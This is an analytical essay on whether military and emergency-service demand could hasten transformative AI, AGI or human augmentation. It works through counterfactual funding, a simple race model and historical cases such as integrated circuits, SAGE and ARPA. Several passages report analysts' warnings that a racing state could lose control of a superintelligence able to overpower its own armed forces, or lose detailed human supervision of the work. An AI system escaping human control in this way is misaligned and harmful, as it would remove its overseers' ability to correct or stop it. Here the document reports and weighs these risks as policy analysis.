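# Whether defence and emergency-response demand could bring advanced AI or human augmentation sooner

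## What would it mean for defence demand to bring these technologies forward?

Defence demand is what armed forces and defence ministries spend, or credibly promise to spend, on research and purchases. Some forecasters and strategists argue that this demand, together with that of the emergency services, will bring advanced AI and human augmentation sooner than commercial demand alone would. Others answer that military money is now small compared with private investment, that it is spent on other things, or that the secrecy and rules attached to it slow work down. How much the two sides disagree depends on what each means by "advanced AI", "human augmentation" and "sooner".

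### What is supposed to arrive

Transformative AI is AI that would change the economy and society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The term comes from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky (2016) set out this definition in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Muehlhauser (2019), also of Open Philanthropy, complained in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* that most readers still took the term to mean something much smaller. He had charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history and found that the change following the industrial revolution was much larger than any produced by the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) similarly distinguishes between levels of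 change, noting that electricity and the internal combustion engine altered many parts of life but that neither alone remade civilisation as farming did. An AI system that cut every army's logistics costs by a fifth would matter to armies but fall far below this bar.

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. *Transformative AI*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, distinguishes AGI, which is defined by its abilities, from transformative AI, which is defined by its effects. AGI might exist for some years before the economy looks different, and a system with large gaps in its abilities might still transform the economy.

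People also disagree about what AGI requires. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, says it must be able to do more or less any cognitive task that humans can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects his definition and most others, partly because his leaves out physical tasks such as moving about. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring AI systems against a well-educated adult. Their test covers ten broad abilities drawn from the psychology of intelligence testing, each worth 10% of the score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories. Those scores are too old to describe the systems of late 2026. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that the score does not directly predict automation or economic effect.

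A timeline is a forecast of when a technology will arrive, best given as probabilities. In 2016, Open Philanthropy forecast at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Defence demand brings a technology forward if it shifts the probabilities towards earlier years. To use invented dates, if the chance of AGI would reach 50% in 2034 without defence demand but reaches 50% in 2033 with it, defence demand has brought the median forecast forward by a year.

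When a transformative technology arrives depends on what "arrive" means. Muehlhauser notes that by 1810 the eventual effect of the industrial revolution may have been almost guaranteed, although most of it had yet to happen. Two people who agree on every event can therefore date a technology's arrival decades apart, because one dates it from when the outcome was settled and the other from when growth figures changed.

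Human augmentation means raising healthy people's abilities above the normal range with drugs, devices, implants or genetic change. Defence planners use the term more loosely. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human Augmentation* (2021), a study that looks ahead to 2050, includes any science or technology that improves human performance, even better sleep schedules. British and German military planners wrote the study together, but it does not state either government's policy. The planners call a technology optimisation if it brings people up to the limit of their biological potential, as laser eye surgery mostly does for sight, and enhancement if it takes them past that limit, as night-vision goggles do. They acknowledge that binoculars also count as enhancement by this test, then turn to technologies closer to the body.

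Very little of this would be transformative. Augmentation is transformative when it greatly improves the reasoning or working ability of many people, as a safe implant would if it let tens of millions of workers learn as fast as only the most able do now. A better prosthetic hand gives a wounded soldier back some of what he lost, but even a hand stronger than the natural one would leave the economy unchanged. A drug that doubled the endurance of five thousand commandos would reach too few people to qualify, and coffee reaches enough people but has too small an effect.

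The planners' chart places genetic modification and brain interfaces among the technologies with the most transformative potential and the least technical maturity. The planners also expect enhancement to grow out of rehabilitation, since a brain interface that helps a stroke patient might later improve a healthy specialist's performance. A military prosthetics programme could therefore affect when transformative augmentation arrives, but anyone making that claim would have to show how one would lead to the other.

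### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Defence demand will speed up AI" can mean any of the following.

1. Defence demand changes what people build. A ministry pays for drone navigation, and a team that would have worked on crop monitoring works on drones.
2. Defence demand makes military use come sooner. An army has an existing language model running on its classified network in 2027, when it would otherwise have waited until 2030.
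3. Defence demand makes the underlying general capability come sooner. A model that can do most of a scientist's work, or an implant that raises healthy people's reasoning, exists in 2031 and would otherwise have come in 2033.

Only the claim about general capability concerns timelines. News of a large military AI contract is usually evidence that armed forces will use AI sooner, or that engineers will spend more time on military problems. It is evidence about when AGI will arrive only if a further argument connects the two.

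Defence demand might bring advanced AI forward if profits from military sales pay for the next, larger model, or if hard use in the field exposes faults that researchers then fix everywhere. But it can also slow progress, because engineers who spend two years fitting a model to radar data have less time to make models more general. Similarly, a pill that keeps pilots awake may reach squadrons early without advancing brain interfaces.

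### The laboratory that would have done it anyway

The further argument has to consider what would have happened without the defence demand, and when. A hypothetical example of a laboratory shows why.

Suppose a laboratory has the chips, the staff and $2 billion promised by investors to train a new model from March to June. It has also settled the training compute, the total number of calculations used to train the model. In January it wins a $200 million contract from a defence ministry and asks its investors for $200 million less. The model comes out in June, but the contract has not brought it forward, because the laboratory would have trained the same model, with the same compute, in the same months without it. This is true even though military money paid for a tenth of the model, the ministry is its first customer, and newspapers describe a breakthrough funded by the military.

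Suppose instead that the laboratory was $200 million short in January and would have needed until September to raise the rest. The contract lets it start six months earlier, so its model comes out in June rather than December. If a rival company was going to release an equally good model in August, the laboratory gains six months, but the world gets the capability only two months sooner.

Or suppose the laboratory was already fully funded, and the ministry wanted a special version for its own secure network. Forty of the best engineers leave the main project to build it, which delays the general model from June to August. The ministry spends $200 million in every version of this example, so we cannot work out how much time a contract gained from its size alone.

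Economists use the term additionality for the share of new public spending that adds to total effort instead of replacing private effort. In the original story it is zero, because the investors' money shrank by as much as the ministry's grew. This is an example of crowding out, in which public spending causes private spending on the same work to fall. Crowding in is the opposite, and it would have happened if the contract had reassured investors enough to put in another $100 million of their own. Neither is safe to assume, because research on government support for company research in general (not defence contracts in particular) has found both. *Information asymmetry, risk aversion and R&D subsidies* reports that about 40–45% of the estimates in existing reviews show either no added research effort or crowding out.

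Even wholly additional money cannot shorten serial time, the time needed for steps that must happen one after another. If a medical trial has to follow its volunteers for two years, more funding will not reduce that to one. A child born from an edited embryo needs about two decades to become an adult worker. AI has serial steps too, but many of them last weeks or months. For that reason alone, the same sum could bring AI and human augmentation forward by very different amounts of time.

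### How the demand could act

Research grants are the most direct way to bring a technology forward. They can pay for work that is too far from a product for a company to fund. A ministry can also guarantee to buy a technology that does not exist yet, which may attract private money before the ministry spends anything.

A state can also remove obstacles that money alone cannot. It can find land and electricity for a data centre, speed up a permit, or loosen the rules on implant trials. Such help could be more useful than a grant to a laboratory that has plenty of money but no power connection.

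Rivalry between states could also bring augmentation forward, if one country's programme alarms another into starting its own. The UK Ministry of Defence study argues that countries may have to develop and use augmentation or else lose influence, prosperity and security to those that do. It says that potential adversaries are already working on it, and warns of an arms race. Because this is a threat described by defence planners, it is weak evidence of how far the adversaries have got. It is better evidence that planners believe in the race, and that belief is enough to increase spending even if it is mistaken. However, the study expects private companies to keep leading augmentation research, because they have more resources and move faster than state institutions. If that is right, most of the work would go ahead without defence ministries.

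Defence demand could also delay these technologies. The simplest way is by diverting resources, as with the forty engineers. Skilled people and advanced chips are scarce, so a military project that takes them leaves fewer for general research.

Secrecy could also delay these technologies, because researchers cannot build on results they never see. In a commercial case from November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the internal research of the AI company Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially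 sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster. McCandlish is an interested party, and nobody has measured any delay to Anthropic's rivals. But if one company's withheld evidence could slow others down, military classification of a whole line of research could do so on a larger scale.

The last route is restrictions on who may work on a system, who may buy it and where it may go. Companies already impose some themselves. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports, for example, that OpenAI has confined its GPT-6 Cyber model to approved security customers. Such a rule slows the spread of an existing capability, while one that kept foreign researchers out of a laboratory could slow the development of the next. A national project, in which a state pools its country's AI talent, chips and money, would probably activate most of the helpful and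 harmful routes at once.

### Why a few months might matter

A gain of three months would matter more in AI than in a slow field, because AI is moving quickly in late 2026. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released twelve major models between 7 October and 18 November, by the count in Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), which brought their total for the year to 44.

The METR assessment is the best outside evidence of how much better the models are, which a count of releases doesn't show well. Its evaluators worked with Anthropic's internal data for about eleven weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their main result: since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The evaluators were confident that faster growth in training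 compute was not the cause. They attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in the research itself, though with a lot of uncertainty.

These numbers warrant caution because they describe only one company, whose redactions keep outsiders from checking them. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's own reservations: the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, the index covers tasks that are easy to check and so may overstate the models' abilities, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later year look fast.

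If the pace of measured progress has roughly doubled since October 2025, six months now bring about as much progress as a year did before. A six-month shift in either direction therefore matters more than it used to, but it is also harder to bring about. A defence programme that adds a fixed amount of progress, enough to save six months at the old pace, would save three months at the new one.

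## Who argues that military demand shortens the wait, and on what grounds?

Writers have linked advanced AI with military rivalry since at least 1993, but few have claimed that the rivalry would make AI arrive earlier. Most of the texts usually cited for that claim make a related one instead, for example that nobody could stop AI or that governments would end up running it.

### From Vinge to the Manhattan Project proposals

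The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He based those dates on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He brought up military competition only later in the essay, to explain why he thought nobody could prevent such intelligence from arriving. He reasoned that every advance in automation brings an advantage, "economic, military, even artistic", so a government that banned one would only ensure that somebody else got it first.

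This claim is about whether AI will come, and armies are only one part of it. It bears on timing if governments would otherwise have banned or slowed the work. For example, if fear of a rival's army stops a parliament from passing a ten-year moratorium, AI may arrive years sooner, even though no ministry has spent anything.

*Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997) came much closer to the modern argument. Gubrud, who was at the University of Maryland, wrote it for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, and most of it concerns machines that would build things, including copies of themselves, molecule by molecule. It also contains an early use of the term "artificial general intelligence", by which Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain and can replace human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. He worried about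 such systems because the pace of weapons development in the Cold War had depended on people. Engineers get tired and go home, and soldiers resist being sent into senseless wars. A state that could replace both would have a war machine that ran without delay or resistance.

Gubrud also expected a race to begin once molecular manufacturing was within reach of, say, a five-year effort. In 1997 nobody was racing towards it, because nobody was close. When the race began, governments and armed forces would stimulate and coordinate national programmes. He thought the cost of reaching the goal would probably be "a steep function of its earliness", so a lead of a few years would be very expensive. He was writing about nanotechnology, but added that most of his points also hold for advanced AI.

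One of his conditions fits AI less well today. He thought that without a compelling threat, sceptics would prevail and research would have to justify itself through immediate payoffs. He expected fear of an enemy to bring in money that commerce would not provide. In AI, the payoffs came first and attracted investors, which leaves a much smaller funding gap for a government that fears an enemy to fill.

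Shulman (2011), then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, described how rivalry could speed up AI development by making states less careful, a route that doesn't depend on money. A competing state could give its AI systems more computing power, letting them work at superhuman speed or in very many copies. Progress would accelerate greatly, but people could no longer supervise the work in detail. He expected the states with the most optimistic or cavalier view of the risks to take the lead.

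The best-known recent version of this argument is *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner (2024). He argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, will give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the United States will have some form of government AGI project "by 27/28". In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the government will take charge and that the leading laboratories will "voluntarily" merge (his quotation marks).

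In that chapter, the government starts the project after a couple more large leaps in capability, when it is already clear that AGI is close. The project is a response to that progress, so it can affect only the remaining wait.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, but "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. A month later Katzke and Futerman (2024) judged in *The Manhattan Trap* that the recommendation had not yet significantly influenced US military and industrial policy. Most people in Washington still wanted a general technological lead over China, which does not require racing to build one particular system.

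*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) attributes the growing calls for government involvement to the laboratories' exposure to espionage and sabotage, and describes all the leading ones as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. This is an argument for better security, which a state could provide without making AGI arrive any sooner.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, predicts a race between the United States and China but does not endorse one, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI*.

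### What has to be true

Put together from these texts, the argument that defence demand brings AGI forward has four premises:

1. AGI, or the superintelligence that might follow it, is militarily decisive.
2. States notice this while there is still time to act.
3. States can add effort that would not otherwise have gone into AI.
4. The added effort shortens the wait.

In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's reconstruction of the case for racing, advocates assume that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first can dominate everyone else, that a country's safety depends on who that is, and that some rival is racing or will race. These assumptions explain why a government might want to hurry, but they don't show that hurrying would work. The debate about racing has dealt at length with whether AGI would be decisive, but a claim about timelines depends mostly on whether states can add effort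 and whether that effort saves time.

The claim that AGI would be militarily decisive is hard to establish. Katzke and Futerman say the new system must bring a very sudden leap in military capability, because other states could keep up with a gradual one, and must be able to defeat nuclear deterrence. They apply these conditions to superintelligence because ordinary AGI might strengthen a country only by spreading through its economy, and the country that invents it first might then not benefit most.

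James Fearon, a political scientist, doubts that even superintelligence could defeat deterrence. He contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports his argument that countermeasures could thwart attempts to find an enemy's submarines and missile launchers or to build a leak-proof missile defence. It also cites other analysts who think spies would soon erase any lead.

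Who is right makes little difference to timing, though. Gubrud thought it implausible that any country would get far enough ahead to disarm the rest, but still expected an arms race because countries would fear that a rival might.

The premise that states notice in time matters more, because it limits how much time a government project can save. If a government starts its project when private companies are eighteen months from AGI, it can save at most eighteen months, and it will spend some of those finding a site and getting security clearances for staff. Gubrud's race allows for a larger saving because it begins with about five years to go, while Aschenbrenner's begins much nearer the end.

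A government can also recognise a technology's military importance without developing it. Electricity was as important to armies as anyone expects AI to be, since a modern force can neither make nor run its weapons without it. Yet private firms developed and spread it, and no government gathered the electrical engineers at a secret site. Steel followed much the same path. In most military technology, an open industry supplies the inputs and the state guards the last few steps, such as using an engine to build a particular bomber. If AGI turns out to be an input of this kind, which users must combine with their own data and tools, defence ministries can buy it instead of developing it.

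A decent reply is that someone could steal a trained model, unlike a power grid, by copying a file. Making a model also takes a very large stock of advanced chips, which a government can find and control much as it can uranium enrichment plants. Nuclear weapons may therefore be the better comparison. I don't think either analogy settles the matter, but the example of electricity does show that military importance alone doesn't lead to a national project.

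A state AI project on the scale of Manhattan or Apollo would add about as much money as investors had already committed to one private programme. Aschenbrenner puts the peak cost of each project at 0.4% of US output, which would be about $100 billion a year now. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* compares that figure with Stargate, a private American data-centre programme to which investors had committed roughly the same amount each year.

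States can also speed development by removing restraints. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a country intent on racing has reason not to impose rules that slow its own developers. Rendall and colleagues quote the Trump administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning. This is Vinge's point again. How much time lighter regulation saves depends on how strict the rules would otherwise have been.

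### A race with five runners

A very simple model shows what the last premise, that added effort shortens the wait, involves. Suppose four companies are trying to build AGI and each has a 5% chance of succeeding in any year, however the others are doing. Their chances add up to roughly 20% a year, and the expected wait for the first success is 1 divided by 0.20, or 5 years. A defence ministry then sets up a fifth project as good as the others. The total rises to 25% and the expected wait falls to 4 years. (Simple addition ignores years in which two projects succeed at once. An exact year-by-year count gives 5.4 and 4.4 years, so the gain is still about a year.)

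The median date moves less, by around eight months, because the average includes a few very long waits that an extra project greatly shortens.

In general, if there are *n* equal developers and each has a yearly chance *p*, the expected wait is 1/(*np*), and one more developer saves 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)*p*) years. The saving shrinks quickly as developers are added. The fifth saves a year, the sixth eight months, the seventh less than six months and the tenth under three. Halving the original wait takes four extra developers, which helps explain why Gubrud expected an earlier arrival to be so expensive.

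All of this assumes that the new project adds researchers and chips to the total. If it instead hires its researchers from the four companies and takes its chips from their orders, each company's chance might drop from 5% to 4%. If the new project's chance is also 4%, the five together make 20%, so the wait is 5 years again, and the ministry has spent a lot of money without bringing AGI closer.

Aschenbrenner predicts that the leading laboratories will merge, not that a fifth competitor will join them. If four laboratories become one, the merged project needs a yearly chance of success above 20% to outperform the companies it replaced. Pooling chips and sharing results might raise its chance above that, but secrecy or the loss of three separate approaches might keep it lower. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate this case and some others.

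| What happens | Combined chance per year | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies and no state project | 20% | 5 years |
| A fifth project, wholly additional | 25% | 4 years |
| A fifth project that takes half its resources from the four | 22.5% | 4.4 years |
| A fifth project that takes all its resources from the four | 20% | 5 years |
| The four merge and lose a quarter of their joint chance | 15% | 6.7 years |
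| A fifth project, which a rival state answers with a sixth | 30% | 3.3 years |
| Five projects, with sabotage halving each one's chance | 12.5% | 8 years |

In the rows with a fifth project, the wait ranges from 3.3 to 8 years, depending on where the resources come from and how other people react.

The model also treats invention as a lottery, in which another project always improves the chance of an early success. AI research may instead be cumulative, with several companies advancing at similar speeds. A fifth project that starts behind and goes no faster would not bring the result sooner; only speeding up the leader would. Or a single obstacle, such as the supply of chips, may be holding everyone up, in which case they will all get past it at about the same time. Progress in AI has depended a lot on steadily growing training compute, which fits the cumulative picture better than the lottery,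 so the model probably overstates how much the fifth project would help.

### Unwise is different from slow

Published critics of an AGI race mostly argue that racing is unwise. Katzke and Futerman argue that it is self-defeating because, if superintelligence is decisive, a country that races towards it gives its enemies a reason to attack, risks losing control of something able to overpower its own armed forces, and gives whoever runs the project enough power to end its democracy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add other possible catastrophes and question how completely the winner would dominate. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, warn that the rival could win, the race could trigger a war, and people could lose control of AI altogether.

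Even if all of this is right, racing could still be faster, and the critics who worry about safety mostly assume that it is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assume that a racing state gives up some safety for speed, and Katzke and Futerman fear that competition will produce superintelligence before anyone can adequately control it. These papers are therefore not evidence that defence demand won't shorten timelines.

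Arguments about whether states should race affect timelines indirectly, since a race can't speed anything up if states decide against it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the racers' view that the choice is a prisoner's dilemma. If both countries hold back, each gets 3 points. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each country therefore does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (4 points instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0). So both race and get 2 points each, when they would have got 3 each by holding back.

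Katzke and Futerman say that the real situation is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it thinks the other will. Lowering the lone racer's payoff from 4 points to 2, because racing alone risks war and loss of control, shows the difference. A state now gets 3 points for holding back and 2 for racing if its rival holds back, but still gets 2 for racing and 0 for holding back if its rival races. Whether there is a race then depends on what each government believes about the other.

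The evidence about those beliefs is mixed. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but they also describe a widespread American belief that a race is already under way. If the payoffs are those of a trust dilemma, that mistaken belief could start a race. Forecasters should therefore track both what China does and what officials in Washington think it is doing.

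There are separate arguments that racing would not bring AGI sooner. One is that it would divert staff and chips. Another is that if AGI is decisive, rivals have a reason to sabotage the project. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might launch a limited attack on American data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, because it preferred the risk of escalation to permanent insecurity. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a world in which countries' threats to sabotage one another's projects slow AI development, and the threats alone may be enough. They warn that such a world is stable only if states can monitor each other's projects and are able to sabotage them, and that it is hard to predict whether either condition would hold.

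A stronger belief that AGI is decisive gives a state more reason to build it, but also gives that state's enemies more reason to wreck what it builds, so the belief does not necessarily bring AGI sooner. No one yet knows which effect is larger, because no state has openly tried either building or wrecking AGI on this scale.

### Will there be a national project?

To his credit, Aschenbrenner dates his forecast "by 27/28", but "some form of government AGI project" is very loose. A new office with a budget might qualify, as might a large contract that left the companies in charge of their own research. The merger of laboratories he describes in the same work would be a far bigger event, and the forecast could come true without it.

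Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants a halt to dangerous AI development, describe a US National Project scenario in which the American government races to develop advanced AI and establishes unilateral control over AI development worldwide. Their three alternatives are an internationally coordinated halt, mutual sabotage, and a continuation of today's light regulation. They expect governments to become more involved as AI gains strategic importance, and they have not seen a credible account of how light regulation could last. Greater government involvement could equally lead to a halt instead of a race.

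A forecast needs a clear test so that people can later agree on whether it came true. One possible test is whether, by 31 December 2028, a US federal agency both pays for most of the country's largest training run and decides what that run is for. A similar test for China would have to distinguish a state project from a private company following state instructions, which is hard to do from outside.

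Surveys of when AGI will arrive do not show how much military demand shortens the wait, because each expert's date already includes whatever that person expects governments to do. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, whose answers implied a 50% chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047.

If forecasters gave two dates for AGI, one assuming a national project and one assuming none, the gap between them would be easy to misread as the project's effect. Suppose they say 2031 with a project and 2036 without. The project may account for part of that gap. The rest exists because governments are more likely to start a project when AGI already looks close, as Aschenbrenner himself expects, so most scenarios with a project are ones in which AGI was coming early anyway. To isolate the project's effect, forecasters would have to imagine the same laboratories,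 with the same chips and recent results, on the day before the government decides, and give one date for each possible decision.

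## What happened when armed forces paid for computing and AI in the past?

No country has yet run a national AGI project, but the US armed forces have paid for computing since the Second World War. Some of that money probably brought technologies forward by a year or more, but some paid for machines that never worked well enough to use, or for work that companies were doing anyway.

### Chips for a missile and a spacecraft

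An integrated circuit, or chip, combines several transistors and other components in one piece of semiconductor. The armed forces wanted something like it because their electronics kept failing. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a RAND paper on the chip industry, cites a 1952 study which found that 60% of the Navy's electronic equipment was not working satisfactorily because of faulty vacuum tubes. Transistors were sturdier than tubes, but new equipment needed so many parts and connections that it still often broke down.

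Each service paid for its own solution. The Navy spent about $5 million between 1950 and 1953 on Tinkertoy, a way of assembling circuits by machine. It worked, but better methods of making transistors had overtaken it by the time it was finished. The Army spent $26 million on a successor called Micromodule. The Air Force preferred "molecular electronics", solid blocks that would do the work of a whole circuit without recognisable separate parts. None of these programmes produced the chip. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated one in September 1958 without government money, and in 1959 Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor worked out how to manufacture it.

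The Air Force later claimed more of the credit for the chip. *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, a mid-1960s report by Air Force Systems Command, attributes the chip to wise Pentagon policy, the command's own management and a "spirited response" from industry. It presents the chip as the first practical result of molecular electronics, whereas Slomovic says the chip did not fit into any of the services' programmes. The Air Force had an interest in claiming credit, and the way Kilby's work was funded supports Slomovic's account.

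Even so, the armed forces influenced the invention. The prospect of large military orders led Texas Instruments to risk its own money. In *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, Mowery (2011) compares this prospect to a prize. Once Kilby had a working device, the Air Force gave the company $1.15 million to develop it.

Private customers were harder to convince. IBM, the largest private buyer of semiconductors, decided against chips for its new System/360 computers. Then in 1962 NASA chose chips for the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer, a decision that critics called reckless, according to the Computer History Museum's *Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon*. The Air Force soon chose them for its Minuteman II nuclear missile. Apollo was a civilian programme, so its purchases were not strictly defence demand, but the usual statistics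 count the two together.

The economist John Tilton compiled the standard figures in 1971. The government shares for 1962 to 1964 are his estimates.

| Year | Chips sold ($ million) | US government's share | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 100% | $50.00 |
| 1963 | 16 | 94% | $31.60 |
| 1964 | 41 | 85% | $18.50 |
| 1965 | 79 | 72% | $8.33 |
| 1966 | 148 | 53% | $5.05 |
| 1967 | 228 | 43% | $3.32 |
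| 1968 | 312 | 37% | $2.33 |

Other counts differ. Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965) put the military share of 1964 chip sales at about 65%, perhaps partly because it did not count NASA as military. A NASA web page's claim that the Apollo computer had used some 60% of the world's chips by 1963 looks too high. The Computer History Museum's *1962* says Apollo used 200,000 chips at $20 to $30 each, or $6 million at most. Even if NASA had bought all of them by the end of 1963, they would have been only 30% of the $20 million of chips sold by then. Minuteman II became the larger customer in 1965, when the contractor for its guidance system bought $16 million of chips, a fifth of that year's total.

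These orders mattered because chips became cheaper as manufacturers gained practice. Mowery, using Tilton's work, reports that costs fell by 20–30% each time the total number ever made doubled. Dividing sales by price in the table gives about 80,000 chips in 1962 and a total of about 244 million by the end of 1968, so the total doubled between eleven and twelve times. The price fell by a factor of 21 over the same period, or about 23% per doubling, which is within the range Mowery reports.

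As a rough estimate from the same arithmetic, the government's purchases put manufacturers a little over a year ahead. If only other customers had bought chips, the industry would have made about 360,000 by the end of 1964 instead of 2.8 million. It actually passed 360,000 in the autumn of 1963.

This estimate could be too high or too low. Military customers often paid more than civilian ones, so civilian buyers may have taken more chips than the average price implies, which would make the gain smaller. But without government orders, the price would have stayed high for longer and many civilian buyers would have waited, which would make the gain larger. Slomovic describes a sceptical view that government intervention brought the industry forward by "a few years" at best. She doesn't quite accept it, because she thinks new uses and better chips drove each other, so nobody can say which came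 first. A gain of one to four years seems reasonable.

It helped that civilians could use almost the same chips. Electronics reported in May 1964 that, according to Fairchild, the company's cheap industrial chips matched the military ones except in the range of temperatures they could withstand. The first commercial computer with chips shipped that year, and IBM's first followed in 1969, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit*.

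### The same customer twenty years later

By 1977 the US government was buying only 12% of American semiconductors, down from 48% in 1960. Many manufacturers no longer wanted its orders, which were small and unpredictable and came with demanding specifications. In 1979 the Pentagon responded with the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit (VHSIC) programme to develop advanced chips for weapons. Its cost grew from about $200 million to almost $1 billion by 1988. Even adjusted for inflation, that was far more than the government had spent on all its chips up to 1965.

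The VHSIC programme met its early target of chips five times better than the best in any laboratory when it began. But Slomovic, writing in 1988, found that companies outside the programme were developing similar chips. Intel had refused to take part and was about to announce a chip with more than a million transistors. General Electric was paying for its own version, about a year behind the VHSIC schedule.

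If a company with no help from the programme was only a year behind, the programme probably brought the general technology forward by no more than about a year. Slomovic thinks the Pentagon's plans may also have spurred on companies outside the programme, in which case the gap might have been wider without those plans. Weapons designers were slow to adopt the new chips.

### An air-defence network and the rise of IBM

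SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, was a network of radars and computers that tracked aircraft approaching the United States. Its computers came out of Whirlwind, a project that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1944 as part of a Navy flight simulator. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes how Whirlwind nearly ended. Its estimated cost rose from $875,000 to almost $3 million, and the Navy planned to cut its annual budget from $1.15 million to $250,000 in 1951. The Air Force then took over most of the funding because air defence needed a computer fast enough to follow aircraft as they flew.

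This is unusually good evidence that the funding supported work that would not have happened otherwise, because the project was about to lose more than three-quarters of its budget and nobody else had offered to replace the lost money.

SAGE cost an estimated $8 billion to $12 billion by the time it was complete in 1963. It worked, but it was designed to stop bombers, and by then the United States was more afraid of missiles. Only about a twentieth of the money went to IBM, which earned just over $500 million for 56 computers.

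That was still a large sum for IBM. IBM says that SAGE brought in 80% of its computing revenue between 1952 and 1955, and Noble reports in *IBM Research Center* that Air Force contracts of all kinds provided over half of its data-processing revenue during the 1950s. The National Research Council estimates that the government paid for roughly three-quarters of the whole computer field at the time.

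Two military projects, Whirlwind and SAGE, contributed a lot to commercial computing. Whirlwind's magnetic-core memory replaced every other kind of computer memory within five years and remained dominant until 1973. IBM used what it learned from SAGE in SABRE, the airline reservation system it marketed in 1964. Kenneth Olsen, an engineer on Whirlwind, founded Digital Equipment Corporation and said his company was based entirely on Whirlwind's technology.

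It is harder to say what would have happened without SAGE. Expectations for civilian computing were low in 1950, when many people thought eight or ten "electronic brains" would be enough for everyone, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Entrance of IBM*. Dr. Dobb's' *History of Computing #1* suggests that without SAGE, IBM might have lacked the money or even the knowledge to develop System/360, which became the most successful computer line of its era.

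But civilian demand was already appearing. J. Lyons, a British company that ran tea shops, had its own business computer working in 1951. IBM launched the 650, a fairly small machine, in 1953 and sold nearly 2,000 of them. Researchers at Harvard and at the electronics company RCA were working on magnetic-core memory at about the same time as the Whirlwind team. Business computing would therefore probably have come at nearly the same time without SAGE.

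Without military funding, large systems that respond to events as they happen, such as SABRE, might well have come several years later, and so might a large supply of programmers. The non-profit company that wrote the software for SAGE had trained more than 10,000 people by 1963, and 6,000 of them had already left for other employers. Its policy was not to match the salaries those employers offered. An ordinary company would have had little reason to train thousands of people who would go on to work for its competitors.

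### ARPA and the first AI laboratories

The Pentagon founded ARPA, the Advanced Research Projects Agency, in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik. In 1962 ARPA opened an office for computing research and hired the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider to run it. President Kennedy had asked for better systems for commanding nuclear forces, but ARPA's director wanted the office to do more basic research that would eventually help with this. The director mostly left Licklider alone, since missile defence took up much more of his time and budget.

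By 1965 ARPA's computing office was spending $15 million a year, far more than other agencies such as the Office of Naval Research spent on computing. Some of this money supported AI laboratories at MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University, which trained much of the first generation of AI researchers. There were no AI products to sell and few other sources of large grants, so ARPA's money probably replaced almost no funding from elsewhere.

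Licklider wanted people to work with computers directly. The research his successors funded on computer graphics and networks led to widely used products within a couple of decades, but AI research did not. AI programs of the 1960s could solve puzzles and move simulated blocks around, but they didn't work in ordinary surroundings. In the early 1970s Congress and the Pentagon pressed for research with a clearer military purpose, and ARPA reduced its support for AI.

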